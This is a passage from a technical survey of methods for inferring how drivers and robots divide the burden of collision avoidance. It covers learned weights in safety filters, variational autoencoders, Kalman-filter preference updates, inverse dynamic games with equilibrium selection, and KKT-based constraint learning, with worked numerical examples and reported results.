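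A second later, one car is usually ahead, and the relative state shows which. The network could then have learned that the car behind yields, yet its weights stayed at one half everywhere. Perhaps drivers continued to contradict one another at the same relative positions. An even split can also come from records in which little happens. On recordings of an intersection, Remy and colleagues found in 2026 that a softmax version of their model learned the same weight for everyone in all situations, which they attributed to the large share of cars travelling at constant speed. Training on the level starts without the mirrored copies, and only on records with an active constraint, would help separate these explanations.

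If contradictory behaviour is the cause, a larger network with the same inputs won't help, because those inputs don't distinguish the drivers. The model needs either an input that does, such as the recent history of the encounter, or an output that can represent several weights at once.

### Error on unseen drivers

Remy and colleagues report no prediction error for the traffic-weaving data, whether on the training records or on others, and do not describe splitting the 19 pairs into training and test groups. Their evidence is a set of plots showing the learned weight across relative states, with arrows comparing desired and actual controls along one trajectory. These plots show that the weights are plausible, but not how accurately the fitted filter predicts what a new pair of drivers will do.

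They also do not compare the fitted model with the unweighted filter, a natural baseline. The two models coincide on the level starts, so the learned weights cannot improve the prediction there. The weights may improve it considerably on the overtaking trials, but the size of the gain is unknown without error figures for both models.

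## Preferences that vary, change or meet in a game

A model that returns one weight for each situation cannot describe drivers who do opposite things in the same position. Remy and colleagues (2026) let the model return a distribution instead, so that it can give each of two opposite allocations a probability of one half. That distribution describes drivers in general, and a robot that has watched one driver for a few seconds can do better by updating its estimate as the encounter unfolds. Both approaches still compute everyone's controls in one optimisation, although each real driver controls only one car. Game-theoretic models drop that simplification, but then it is unclear which of several possible outcomes the drivers will settle on.

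### A distribution over weights

The model takes a scene $s$, which contains the agents' positions, speeds and headings, and returns samples of the weight vector $w$. The most direct way to fit it is to draw weights from the model's distribution, solve the safety filter for each draw and minimise the average discrepancy between predicted and recorded controls. Remy and colleagues first state the learning problem this way.

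Taken literally, that objective brings back the averaging problem. In the earlier mixture of approaching cars, half with $w_1=0.2$ and half with $w_1=0.8$, a model that draws each value half the time matches the recorded pair half the time. Its mean squared error is 0.56, against 0.28 for a model that always returns 0.5. Spreading the draws can never give a lower error than the best single weight, so training would shrink the distribution to a point.

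The method that Remy and colleagues actually use, a conditional variational autoencoder, maximises the likelihood of the recorded controls instead. It represents whatever the scene leaves open, such as who decides to yield, by a latent variable $z$, a short list of numbers that nobody observes (and no relation of the softmax scores in the previous section). The model has three parts:

- The prior network computes a Gaussian distribution $p(z\mid s)$ from the scene alone.
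- The encoder computes a Gaussian distribution $q(z\mid s,u)$ from the scene and the recorded controls, so its output can depend on who yielded.
- The decoder turns $z$ into weights $w=g(z)$ and passes them through the safety filter, which returns the predicted controls $\hat u$.

Only training needs the encoder. Afterwards, an analyst samples $z$ from the prior network and decodes it.

The recorded controls are assumed to equal the prediction plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Their likelihood is an integral over every possible $z$, which has no closed form, so training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm, the evidence lower bound:

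$$
\begin{aligned}
\log p(u\mid s)&=\log\int p(u\mid s,z)\,p(z\mid s)\,dz=\log\,\mathbb E_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(u\mid s,z)\,p(z\mid s)}{q(z\mid s,u)}\right]\\
&\ge\;\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(u\mid s,z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid s,u)\,\|\,p(z\mid s)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second expression comes from multiplying and dividing by $q$. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they agree. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, use the same bound and note that the gap between its two sides is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of $z$ given the recording. Raising the bound therefore improves both the fit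 and the encoder.

Up to a constant, the first term is $-\|u-\hat u\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, averaged over the encoder's samples. These samples can suit the recorded pair rather than the average pair, so the bound can stay high even when the distribution is wide. The second term is a penalty for using information that the scene does not contain. Telling apart two equally likely outcomes adds a penalty of at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$ on average. With a noise variance of 0.1, removing the squared error of 0.28 raises the first term by about 1.4, so the two-peaked distribution gives a higher bound.

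The result depends on $\sigma$, which the analyst can fix or learn. In this example, if the assumed noise variance is 0.28 or more, the likelihood is highest for a single weight of 0.5, because noise can then account for the difference between yielding and pressing on.

### Why the weights are not the latent variable

Remy and colleagues considered and rejected a simpler design in which $z$ is the weights themselves and the safety filter is the whole decoder. Gaussian latent variables make training easy because the divergence between two Gaussians has a closed formula and gradients can pass through a sample written as a mean plus scaled random noise. But a Gaussian has only one peak, so if the weights were Gaussian, a distribution covering 0.2 and 0.8 would also give high probability to 0.5, which describes nobody. A latent distribution with several peaks would fix this, but training would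 be slower and less stable.

They therefore keep $z$ Gaussian and use a neural network to compute the weights from $z$ before passing them to the safety filter. The network can turn a distribution with one peak into a distribution with two. For example, if $z$ is a standard Gaussian number and $w_1=0.5+0.3\tanh(10z)$, about 94% of the samples of $w_1$ lie within 0.1 of either 0.2 or 0.8.

### The corridor test

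Remy and colleagues tested this on two simulated agents approaching each other in a corridor, each with a constant desired acceleration. Half the time one agent had a weight near 0.8 and the other near 0.2, and the rest of the time these were swapped. The weights became slightly more uneven as the distance between the agents grew. The safety filter turned the weights into controls. The model received the relative positions and speeds but no history that could indicate who would yield.

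The networks were small, with three hidden layers of 16 units and a two-dimensional latent variable. After 40 passes through the data, the sampled weights formed two clusters in the right places, and the accelerations they produced closely followed the true distribution. A second version, which used a discrete latent variable with one category for each cluster, also recovered the pattern. It was sensitive to the number of categories and the size of the latent variable, so Remy and colleagues continued with the Gaussian version.

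The test simulates the situation that may have caused the single-weight network to fail on the level starts. It shows that the new model can represent and learn two opposite allocations, at least when the same filter generated the data. Testing the new model on the level starts would have been more informative, because nobody yet knows whether contradictory drivers caused the earlier failure.

Two clusters could also mean either that half the drivers always yield or that every driver yields half the time. The model can't distinguish these cases because it predicts weights for a single moment. A simulation that draws new weights ten times a second could therefore make one driver alternate between yielding and pressing on. The full version, which Remy and colleagues tried on recordings of a real intersection, also uses up to three seconds of history. This should help it stay with one cluster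 once a driver has started to brake.

### Updating the estimate during an encounter

Watching a driver can quickly reveal their preferences. If the weights $0.2$ and $0.8$ are equally likely beforehand and the noise variance is 0.1, a single record of the two approaching cars typically shifts the odds to nearly 280 to 1 in favour of the true weight. Real records are less informative because the model is only approximate and successive records share the same errors, but a second or two of interaction should still provide a lot of evidence.

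Chavez Armijos and colleagues, whose automated car changes lanes among human drivers, update their estimate with an extended Kalman filter. A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate $\Theta$ of some unknown quantities together with a covariance matrix $P$, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is. Here $\Theta$ contains the coefficients of the margin function $\alpha$ and the penalties on each driver's deviation and effort. The inputs are the observed trajectory $\xi_t$ of the surrounding cars and a forecast of what each driver would do without interaction, which plays the part of the desired control. The inner problem turns these into a predicted trajectory $\hat h(\Theta)$. One update reads

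$$
\begin{aligned}
P^-&=P_{t-1}+C_\Theta,\\
K&=P^-H^\top\big(HP^-H^\top+C_\nu\big)^{-1},\\
\Theta_t&=\Theta_{t-1}+K\big(\xi_t-\hat h(\Theta_{t-1})\big),\\
P_t&=(I-KH)\,P^- .
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line adds uncertainty, because the preference may have drifted since the last observation. The gain $K$ determines how far the estimate moves for a given prediction error, and it is large when the estimate is uncertain and the observation noise $C_\nu$ is small. The last line reduces the uncertainty. The matrix $H$ is the derivative of the predicted trajectory with respect to the parameters, obtained by differentiating the KKT conditions of the inner problem. The adjoint shortcut does not apply, because the Kalman filter uses all of $H$.

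For the driver who follows 20 metres behind a car travelling at 20 metres per second, the model predicts a speed of $30-0.5m$ when the margin is $m$ metres, so $H=-0.5$. Suppose the estimate of $m$ is 10 with a variance of 4 after the first line, and the speed measurement has a variance of 1. The model predicts 25, but the driver travels at 24. The gain is $-1$, so the estimate rises to 11 and its variance halves to 2. A second identical observation, without drift, raises the estimate to 11.3. Further identical observations move it in ever smaller steps towards 12, the value that reproduces the recorded speed.

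At a gap of 40 metres, the same driver travels at the desired speed of 30 whether the margin is 10 or 15. The derivative $H$ is then zero, so the gain is zero and the estimate doesn't change, while its variance grows by $C_\Theta$ at each step. This is an improvement on plain gradient descent, which also leaves the estimate unchanged but doesn't show the growing uncertainty. But the Kalman filter can still get stuck at a bad estimate under which the constraint is inactive, just as gradient descent can.

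Chavez Armijos and colleagues warn that the automated car's behaviour affects what it can learn. A car that starts with very conservative parameters keeps away from its neighbours, so they rarely have to reveal their margins. The method also represents its uncertainty as a single Gaussian, so when two opposite possibilities remain open, the estimate again falls between them.

### Tightening the constraint

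The covariance matrix is useful for planning. Chavez Armijos and colleagues require the barrier inequality between the automated car and each neighbour to hold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, given the uncertainty in the coefficients. For a margin function $\alpha(b)=\theta_1b$ with one uncertain coefficient, estimated as $\hat\theta_1$ with standard deviation $s$, this becomes

$$\dot b\;\ge\;-\hat\theta_1b+\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)\,s\,b ,$$

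where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At their setting of $\varepsilon=0.25$, its value is 0.67. For the two approaching cars at $b=3$, with $\hat\theta_1=1$ and $s=0.2$, the limit on the closing speed falls from 0.75 to 0.65. As the estimate becomes more certain, the limit returns to 0.75.

The published inequality subtracts the extra term instead of adding it, which would raise the limit to 0.85 and make an uncertain car less cautious. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes a tighter constraint and the simulated car with fixed parameters became more cautious when the term was switched on. The risk level is also rather high for a safety guarantee, because it allows a one-in-four chance of breaking the inequality at each moment. However, breaking it at a positive $b$ means that the car is approaching too fast, not that it has collided.

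### The simulated lane change

In the test, a simulated automated car was behind a slower car on a motorway and had to merge between two cars in the target lane. One of these two, the neighbour in the table below, started almost level with the automated car. Both were travelling at 25 metres per second, and every car had a target speed of 30 metres per second. Speed disruption is the squared deviation from that target, summed or averaged over the run.

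| Planner | Duration (s) | Neighbour's total speed disruption | Neighbour's average speed disruption | Time per preference update (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 5.95 | 1,058 | 8.9 | – |
| Fixed parameters, tightened constraint | 19.95, no lane change | 509 | 1.3 | – |
| Kalman filter, direct estimate | 14.5 | 923 | 3.9 | 0.28 |
| Kalman filter with neural network | 16.3 | 821 | 2.8 | 0.35 |

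The planner with fixed parameters cut in quickly and forced the neighbour to brake. With a tighter constraint, it never changed lanes, so it disturbed the neighbour least. The two learning planners completed the lane change and reduced the neighbour's total disruption by 13% and 22% compared with the fixed planner that cut in. Average disruption fell by more than half, partly because the manoeuvre took about two and a half times as long.

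The study suggests, from one scenario with one set of starting positions, that a fixed allowance for uncertainty can leave a car unable to proceed, and that an allowance that shrinks as the car learns avoids this. Every "human" driver was simulated, so the study provides no evidence about real people's margins. The learned parameters settled faster with the neural network, but a parameter can settle on a wrong value. The update was also too slow for use on the road, since it took 0.28 to 0.35 seconds on a desktop processor and the simulation advanced in steps of 0.05 seconds.

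### When each driver solves a separate problem

A joint filter chooses all the controls in one optimisation, as if a single planner steered every car. In a game, each driver chooses only their own controls to minimise their own cost, given what the others do. The predicted behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, as in the model of social value orientation. More precisely, it is a generalised Nash equilibrium, because constraints such as collision avoidance let one driver's choice limit what another may do.

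The two kinds of model can imply different preferences for the same behaviour. Suppose the two approaching drivers have no hard constraint but dislike closing fast. Each minimises the squared deviation from the desired speed plus $c$ times the squared closing speed. With $c=0.5$, each driver at equilibrium drives 0.5 below the desired speed, and the gap closes at 1. A single planner who minimised the sum of the two costs would slow each driver by 0.67, because the sum includes the benefit to the other driver when one car slows. An analyst who fitted the single-planner model to the equilibrium behaviour would therefore estimate $c=0.25$, half the true value.

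The deviation-weight filter avoids this error because each term of its objective depends on only one agent's control. But predictive models in which each driver plans a whole trajectory and dislikes coming close to others usually contain shared terms.

### Differentiating an equilibrium

Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, fit the parameters of such a game by gradient descent. Each player $i$ has a Lagrangian $L_i$, formed from that player's cost and constraints. At an equilibrium every player's KKT conditions hold, and stacking them gives one system:

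$$
\begin{aligned}
&\nabla_{\tau_i}L_i(\tau,\lambda_i,\lambda_{\text{sh}};\theta)=0,\qquad 0\le g_i(\tau_i)\perp\lambda_i\ge0\qquad\text{for every player } i,\\
&0\le g_{\text{sh}}(\tau)\perp\lambda_{\text{sh}}\ge0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\tau_i$ is player $i$'s planned trajectory, $g_i$ contains private constraints such as speed limits, $g_{\text{sh}}$ contains the shared ones, and $\perp$ means that in each pair at least one of the two quantities is zero. For brevity, the system omits the multipliers of the dynamics. Such systems are called mixed complementarity problems, and established software solves them.

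Implicit differentiation then works as before, and solving one linear system gives the rate of change of all players' trajectories together. Unlike the matrix for a single optimisation, this system's matrix need not be symmetric, because its rows come from different players' costs.

In the example with closing speeds, suppose the two drivers have separate coefficients, $c_1=c_2=0.5$. Raising $c_1$ increases the speed driver 1 gives up at a rate of 0.75 per unit and reduces the speed driver 2 gives up at a rate of 0.25. Differentiating driver 1's problem with driver 2's speed held fixed would leave out driver 2's response and give a rate of 0.67 for driver 1.

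The complete method runs online. The robot keeps the last ten observations of the other cars, which may be incomplete and noisy. It takes up to 30 gradient steps to find a single best estimate of the parameters, the one that makes those observations most likely. It then solves the game with that estimate, carries out its own first control and starts again. In the experiments, the unknown parameters were the other drivers' goals, or their preferred lanes and speeds, which belong to the desired control and are not safety preferences. The same derivative would also cover a margin inside a constraint, but Liu and colleagues left that to future work.

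Their largest test had a robot merge from a ramp onto a road with six other simulated cars, 100 times for each method:

| Method | Collisions | Error in predicted trajectory (m) | Error in parameters | Time per step (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable game | 1 | 1.89 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Game fitted without inequality constraints | 7 | 2.01 | 1.93 | 0.63 |
| Game with a fixed guess of the others' aims | 8 | 8.18 | 2.44 | 0.03 |
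| Others predicted to keep their velocity | 43 | 3.07 | – | 0.03 |

Leaving the constraints out of the fitting quadrupled the parameter error but raised the trajectory error by only 6%. A car held up by traffic looks much like a car that prefers to go slowly, so a model can predict its motion well even with the wrong preferences. The other cars also played exactly the kind of game the robot assumed. Two experiments with small ground robots, one of which followed a walking person, showed that the method runs on real hardware, though with seven cars it was too slow for real time.

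### Distributions over game parameters

A single best estimate of an agent's preferences is risky early in an encounter, when there are few observations. *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (Liu, Peters and colleagues, 2024) instead learns a prior distribution over game parameters and an encoder that narrows it as observations arrive. A network maps a Gaussian latent variable to game parameters, and a game solver turns these into trajectories. Remy and colleagues' later model uses a safety filter in place of the game solver. Once trained, the model can draw 1,000 samples in about 7 milliseconds without running the game solver.

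The test was a simulated intersection where an oncoming driver either turned left across the robot's path or went straight, with equal probability. In the hardest of the 1,500 trials, the driver turned left and arrived first. A trial counted as a collision if the robot came closer to the other car than a robot with full knowledge ever did. Maximum likelihood estimation led to collisions in 17.05% of these hardest trials, hardly better than the 17.83% from picking a goal at random from the learned prior. Before the driver begins to turn, a wide range of goals fits the observations equally well, and the estimate was usually that the driver would go straight. Planning with the most probable goal under the learned distribution reduced the rate to 0.78%, and planning with the whole distribution reduced it to zero.

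Liu and colleagues also show that the model's inferences remain uncertain when behaviour contains little information about a preference. When a slow car blocks a driver who wants to go faster, the driver's speed contains almost no information about the desired speed, and the inferred distribution stays wide and close to the prior. Such estimates depend on a good prior. The simulated drivers came from the same distribution in training and testing, but that match would not be guaranteed for a robot in a new city.

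Jain and colleagues add camera images as an input. In one simulation, where blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, the images reduced the collision rate in the hardest setting from 1.57% to zero. With 500 runs per method, that is a difference of fewer than eight collisions. The colour of a real car does not indicate where it will go, although turn signals provide similar information.

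Other recent work estimates more kinds of parameters. *Aerial GRIPPER* (2026) estimates an objective weight of an uncooperative target in flight by differentiating through the equilibrium conditions, while the pursuer plans its own moves. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) infers what each agent believes about the others' objectives. These beliefs matter for yielding, since a driver may give way out of courtesy or because they think the other car will not stop.

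### Several equilibria

In a game with the hard constraint restored, the two approaching cars may close at no more than 0.75, and each driver minimises only the squared deviation from the desired speed. If car 2 travels at $-0.75$, car 1's best response is to stop, and if car 1 stops, car 2's best response is to travel at $-0.75$. The behaviour that a weight of 0.2 produced is therefore an equilibrium. The opposite outcome, in which car 2 stops, is also an equilibrium, as is every other way of dividing the required 1.25 reduction in speed between the cars. Multiplying a driver's cost by a deviation weight does not rule out any of these equilibria, because the driver's best response stays the same. The game therefore predicts that the cars will not collide, but not which one will give way.

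*On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria* (2022) notes that this is normal for games with shared constraints, even convex ones. It happens in the example because the KKT conditions give only three different equations for four unknowns (two speeds and two multipliers) if each driver has a separate multiplier for the shared constraint. The matrix for implicit differentiation is then singular, and the derivative does not exist.

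The usual remedy goes back to Rosen, who required the multipliers to be equal for all players. Under suitable conditions, exactly one such normalised equilibrium exists. Liu and colleagues adopted this rule in 2022 "to encode equal constraint satisfaction responsibility". Some solvers apply it automatically. *ALGAMES* (2021), a fast solver for driving games, keeps the multipliers equal at every iteration, although its solution lies within a family of equilibria when collision constraints are active.

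Assuming equal multipliers affects which equilibrium is selected. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2025) describes a race in which car 3 wants to help car 1 beat car 2, which is stuck behind car 3. In the normalised equilibrium, where the multipliers are equal, car 3 drives forward and lets car 2 advance. Staying put is also an equilibrium, and it would save car 3 effort and block car 2.

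Assuming the wrong selection rule distorts the inferred parameters. Suppose the recorded speeds are $0$ and $-0.75$, and an analyst assumes equal multipliers with unweighted costs. Under that assumption, both drivers gave up the same amount, so the model can fit the recording only by changing their desired speeds. The estimated desired speed is then 0.75 lower for car 1 than for car 2, so a driver who yielded appears to have wanted to go slower.

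Pustilnik and Borrelli make the choice of equilibrium a parameter. They give player $i$ the multiplier $\rho_i\lambda$, where the positive shares $\rho_i$ can add up to one, and prove that under their convexity assumptions every solution of the resulting KKT conditions is an equilibrium. In the two-car example, car 1 gives up $1.25\,\rho_1$, so the recorded behaviour corresponds to $\rho_1=0.8$. The joint filter reaches the same point with $w_1=0.2$ and $w_2=0.8$. In general, $\rho_1=w_2$ for two such cars, so the deviation weights in a joint filter determine which equilibrium of the family it picks.

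Designers can also set the shares. *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2025) simulates a person and a robot carrying a long load together. When the person's share is 0.05, the person walks straight to the goal and the robot takes the long way round, while equal shares divide the effort more evenly. In *Who Bears the Burden?*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) choose the shares that maximise the agents' total reward, which was up to 29% higher than with other ways of dividing the penalty. Neither study infers shares from recorded behaviour. But Cao and colleagues also prove that, in convex games that meet their regularity conditions, each set of positive shares selects exactly one equilibrium, which changes smoothly with the shares. Gradient-based fitting needs both properties, so an analyst could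 estimate shares from trajectories in much the same way as deviation weights.

Shares do not solve the problem when the equilibria are separate, such as passing on the left or on the right. The solver then returns whichever one it reaches first, and if the recorded drivers chose the other, the outer problem changes the preferences to compensate. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (2026) shows that rescaling the update steps leaves all equilibria in place but can change which one the process approaches. Pustilnik and Borrelli (2026) caution in *Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* that a solution of the KKT conditions may not be an equilibrium in non-convex games. Starting the solver from the recorded trajectory reduces the risk of reaching the wrong solution. Methods that check whether the recorded actions satisfy the KKT conditions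 avoid choosing between equilibria, because the recording supplies one.

Knowing the equilibrium is still not enough to determine the preferences. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) finds that one set of cost parameters can allow several equilibria, and that several sets can produce the same one. The meaning of a fitted weight can also be ambiguous. In the two-car example, a weight of 0.2 may describe a driver who does not mind slowing down. It may equally describe two drivers with identical preferences who follow a local custom about who goes first. In that case the weight reflects the custom and would change if the same driver moved to another town.

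## Inferring constraints without solving the inner problem

Fitting preferences by gradient descent requires solving the safety optimisation for every record at every step. In a game, the solver may also return a different equilibrium from the one the recorded agents chose. An analyst can avoid both problems by substituting the recorded action into the conditions it should satisfy and looking for parameters that make them hold. The weakest such condition is that the constraint permits the action. Requiring the action to be optimal as well gives sharper estimates, but the analyst then needs to know the agent's objective.

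### Shares that permit the recorded actions

Cosner and colleagues train their additive shares with the weaker condition. They assume that each driver minimises some unknown cost subject to the driver's own part of the barrier inequality. Let $c_i$ be the left-hand side of that inequality at the recorded action, so that the constraint reads $c_i\ge s_i$. The training loss is

$$\|s\|+\sum_{\text{records}}\Big[p_1\sum_i\max(0,\,s_i-c_i)+p_2\max\Big(0,-\sum_i s_i\Big)-p_3\sum_i s_i\Big],$$

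with $p_1=1$, $p_2=10$ and $p_3=0.01$. The $p_1$ term penalises shares that the recorded action violates. The $p_2$ term penalises a negative sum of shares, which would break the guarantee of joint safety, and the $p_3$ term rewards large shares. Computing $c_i$ takes only the barrier, $\alpha$, the dynamics and the record. The analyst does not need a desired control, which is the hardest thing to specify in the deviation-weight model.

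When the two approaching cars have recorded speeds $0$ and $-0.75$, $c_1=1.5$ and $c_2=-1.5$. Each share must be no greater than its $c$ value, and the shares must add up to at least zero, so the only solution is $s_1=1.5$ and $s_2=-1.5$. If the recorded speeds are instead $0.3$ and $-0.3$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both $0.3$, and many pairs of shares are consistent with the recorded speeds, including an even split. The $p_3$ term then favours $0.3$ for both shares.

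The reason for preferring large shares comes from the maximum-entropy model of behaviour, in which an agent chooses among the permitted actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their reward $R$:

$$P(u\mid x,s)=\frac{e^{R(x,u)}}{\sum_{v\text{ permitted}}e^{R(x,v)}}\quad\text{if } u \text{ is permitted, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Raising a share forbids some actions, which removes their terms from the sum. This makes the recorded action more probable, as long as the constraint still permits it. Suppose car 1 can choose speeds from $-1$ to $1$ in steps of 0.25 and has the same reward for each. A share of zero permits six of these speeds, so the recorded speed of 0 has a probability of one sixth. A share of 1.5 permits five, which raises the probability to one fifth, and any larger share forbids the recorded speed. With unequal rewards the probabilities differ, but the tightest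 constraint that permits the data still has the highest likelihood, so the analyst does not need to know $R$.

The fit allows a few violations. If we ignore the norm and the rule about the sum, raising a share slightly worsens the objective in proportion to $p_1$ for each record that violates the share and improves it in proportion to $p_3$ for every record, so the best share is the one that 1% of the recorded actions violate. The few most assertive drivers in each situation therefore determine the share, and errors in their estimated accelerations affect it directly.

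The method also cannot distinguish an obliging driver from one who is not in a hurry. If car 1's desired speed is zero, its driver gives up nothing by standing still, yet $c_1$ is again 1.5 and the fitted share is that of a very obliging driver. This matters less in a large dataset, where some drivers in the same situation are in a hurry and their behaviour reveals the limit that drivers keep to. Where such drivers are rare, the fitted share is too high.

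Contradictory drivers cause the same problem here as they do with deviation weights. If half the pairs drive at $(0,-0.75)$ and half at $(0.75,0)$, every division with $s_2=-s_1$ and $s_1$ between $-1.5$ and $1.5$ gives the same total violation, so the norm selects the even split.

Cosner and colleagues compute the shares with a neural network that takes an image of the scene and the relative states of two vehicles. Their data lack lane directions, so they keep only pairs whose headings differ by at most 100 degrees. The trained network sensibly gives a driver a larger share towards a car in front than towards one behind, and gives a car waiting at an intersection a large share towards crossing traffic. On a two-lane road, all the shares they plot are positive, which they interpret as somewhat conservative driving. The shares may be positive partly because the training loss rewards large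 ones.

### Stationarity as an equation for the weight

If the desired controls are known, the KKT conditions give more. Put the recorded speeds $0$ and $-0.75$ into the stationarity conditions of the two-car filter:

$$w_1(0-1)+\lambda=0,\qquad(1-w_1)(-0.75+1)-\lambda=0 .$$

These are two linear equations in two unknowns, with the solution $w_1=\lambda=0.2$. In general, if the drivers give up speeds $d_1$ and $d_2$, then $w_1=d_2/(d_1+d_2)$. The analyst doesn't need to solve the filter, choose a starting guess or take any gradient steps.

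With noisy data the equations no longer hold exactly, so analysts usually minimise the residuals, the amounts by which the equations fail. This gives a different answer from matching the predicted actions. Suppose every record has the geometry of the example, and each speed carries independent noise with a variance of 0.1, as in Remy and colleagues' synthetic tests. Minimising the squared stationarity residuals alone then gives an estimate that converges to 0.234 instead of 0.2 as the number of records grows. A true weight of 0.8 becomes 0.766. The estimate is biased because the noisy speeds multiply the unknown weight. Matching the filter's predictions avoids this bias here because the recorded speeds enter that loss only as targets.

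Complementary slackness is even more fragile. If car 1's recorded speed is $-0.1$ instead of 0, the gap closes at 0.65, below the limit of 0.75. The constraint then looks inactive, so complementary slackness forces $\lambda$ to zero, and the weight that minimises the sum of absolute stationarity residuals is also zero. Penalising violations of complementary slackness instead of forbidding them gives a weight of 0.185, close to the true value.

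### Mixed-integer programs

When the unknown is in the constraint, complementary slackness multiplies the unknown constraint value by an unknown multiplier. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, remove this product with a variable $z$ that can only be 0 or 1:

$$0\le\lambda\le Mz,\qquad 0\le\text{distance to the boundary}\le M(1-z),$$

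where $M$ is a large constant. If $z=0$ the multiplier is zero, and if $z=1$ the agent is exactly on the boundary. Further binary variables cover obstacles shaped like boxes, where the agent must be beyond at least one face but may choose which. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, and standard software can search it for parameters and multipliers that make every demonstration locally optimal. Here a demonstration is a whole recorded trajectory. The cost may also contain unknown weights, provided that they enter it linearly.

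The search can return all the consistent parameters instead of one estimate. For the driver who wants to travel at 30 metres per second behind a car doing 20, a record of 30 metres per second at a gap of 40 metres is consistent with any margin up to 20 metres. A gap above 20 metres is then safe under every consistent margin, and no positive gap is unsafe under all of them. Gradient descent on the same record would return its starting guess. A second record, of 24 metres per second at a gap of 20 metres, leaves 12 metres as the only consistent margin.

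Chou and colleagues prove that any state which is safe under all parameters consistent with the demonstrations is truly safe, because the true parameter is always among them. The proof assumes that the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal and that the constraint has the assumed form. For imperfect demonstrations, they penalise violations of stationarity and complementary slackness, but lose the guarantee because there is no general relation between how suboptimal a trajectory is and how badly it violates the KKT conditions.

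In the most relevant test, a robot arm served drinks. The unknowns were 15 numbers, including the edges of the bar, limits on tilting the glass, and a zone around the customer that the arm should keep out of. Five imperfect human demonstrations in virtual reality were enough to recover the safe and unsafe regions, and the optimisation problem took 17.2 seconds to solve. In a second test, with a simulated quadrotor, the method recovered 23 parameters from six demonstrations in 19.4 seconds, although the cost weights were known only to lie between 0.01 and 3.

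Inferring constraints depends less on the number of unknown cost weights than on which preferences those weights allow. In a small planar example, 20 unknown weights did not impair inference as long as each penalised movement. But two weights that could be negative made it impossible to learn anything, because the demonstrator might have enjoyed taking a detour. For traffic, this suggests that an analyst doesn't need to know how much of a hurry a driver is in, but must exclude motives that would explain slowing down without a constraint.

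### Several agents

*Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) extends the program to games by imposing every agent's KKT conditions at once. With simple dynamics and circular keep-out zones, solving took 0.03 seconds for two agents and 6.24 seconds for 100. Box-shaped zones need more binary variables, and solving took 5.37 seconds for only ten agents.

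Each agent has its own multipliers in this program, so they can show how the agents divide the effort of yielding, although Zhang and colleagues do not use them for that. In the two-car game with unweighted costs, the recorded speeds $0$ and $-0.75$ imply multipliers of 1 and 0.25. Their ratio of 4 to 1 describes the same division of effort as a deviation weight of 0.2. An analyst could therefore read this division off the multipliers after fitting the constraint.

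In the main comparison, the rival method represented collision avoidance as a penalty in each agent's cost function that grows as the agents approach each other, and fitted the penalty's weight. Over 100 demonstrations, plans based on the fitted penalty broke the true constraint 36% of the time, while plans based on the learned constraint never did. The learned constraint had an advantage because the demonstrators obeyed a hard constraint of the assumed form, whereas people may well behave more as the penalty method assumes.

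In another of their tests, the simulated agents avoided an ellipse, but the learner assumed that the forbidden region was made of boxes. Three boxes approximated the ellipse reasonably well and made the stationarity residual exactly zero, so a zero residual does not prove that the assumed shape is correct. On real ground robots, which did not follow their planned paths perfectly, the method recovered box constraints less accurately, but the resulting plans were still safe.

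### Better trajectories that nobody took

KKT conditions describe only the immediate surroundings of a trajectory. If someone walks around a patch of floor, a thin barrier touching the path at its widest point would make the detour locally optimal, so the conditions don't determine whether the rest of the patch is forbidden. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, had earlier used a global argument. If the demonstrator chose the best safe path and a straight line would have scored better on the same objective, something on the straight line must be forbidden. They sample many better-scoring trajectories that obey the known constraints, divide the space into cells, and look for a set of forbidden cells that includes at least one cell on each of these trajectories and none on the demonstrations.

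Zhang and colleagues combine the two ideas in their 2026 paper, in a method called Counterfactual KKT. It represents the constraint by a neural network and does not need known dynamics:

1. Train a second network on the demonstrations to predict the next state.
2. Train the constraint network so that the recorded transitions approximately satisfy the KKT conditions.
3. Perturb short stretches of recorded controls and simulate the results with the learned dynamics.
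4. Keep the simulated stretches that earn more than the recorded controls, counting an estimate of later rewards, and train the constraint network to mark them as unsafe.

The second step is only loosely a KKT method. It computes the multiplier as a fixed function of the constraint value and applies the KKT conditions to each moment separately, because the full-trajectory version was numerically unstable.

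The natural alternative is inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which solves an inner problem, usually many times. It trains a policy to maximise reward under the current guess of the constraint, compares the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, and revises the guess. This works with unknown dynamics and constraints of any shape, but requires much trial and error, some of it unsafe. Offline versions instead use a fixed dataset, which must include behaviour that may break the constraint. *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* extends the idea to several agents, learning their rewards in an outer problem and their constraints and policies in an inner one. For traffic recordings, the trial and error would have to happen in a simulator with realistic drivers, and building one requires much of the knowledge the analyst is looking for.

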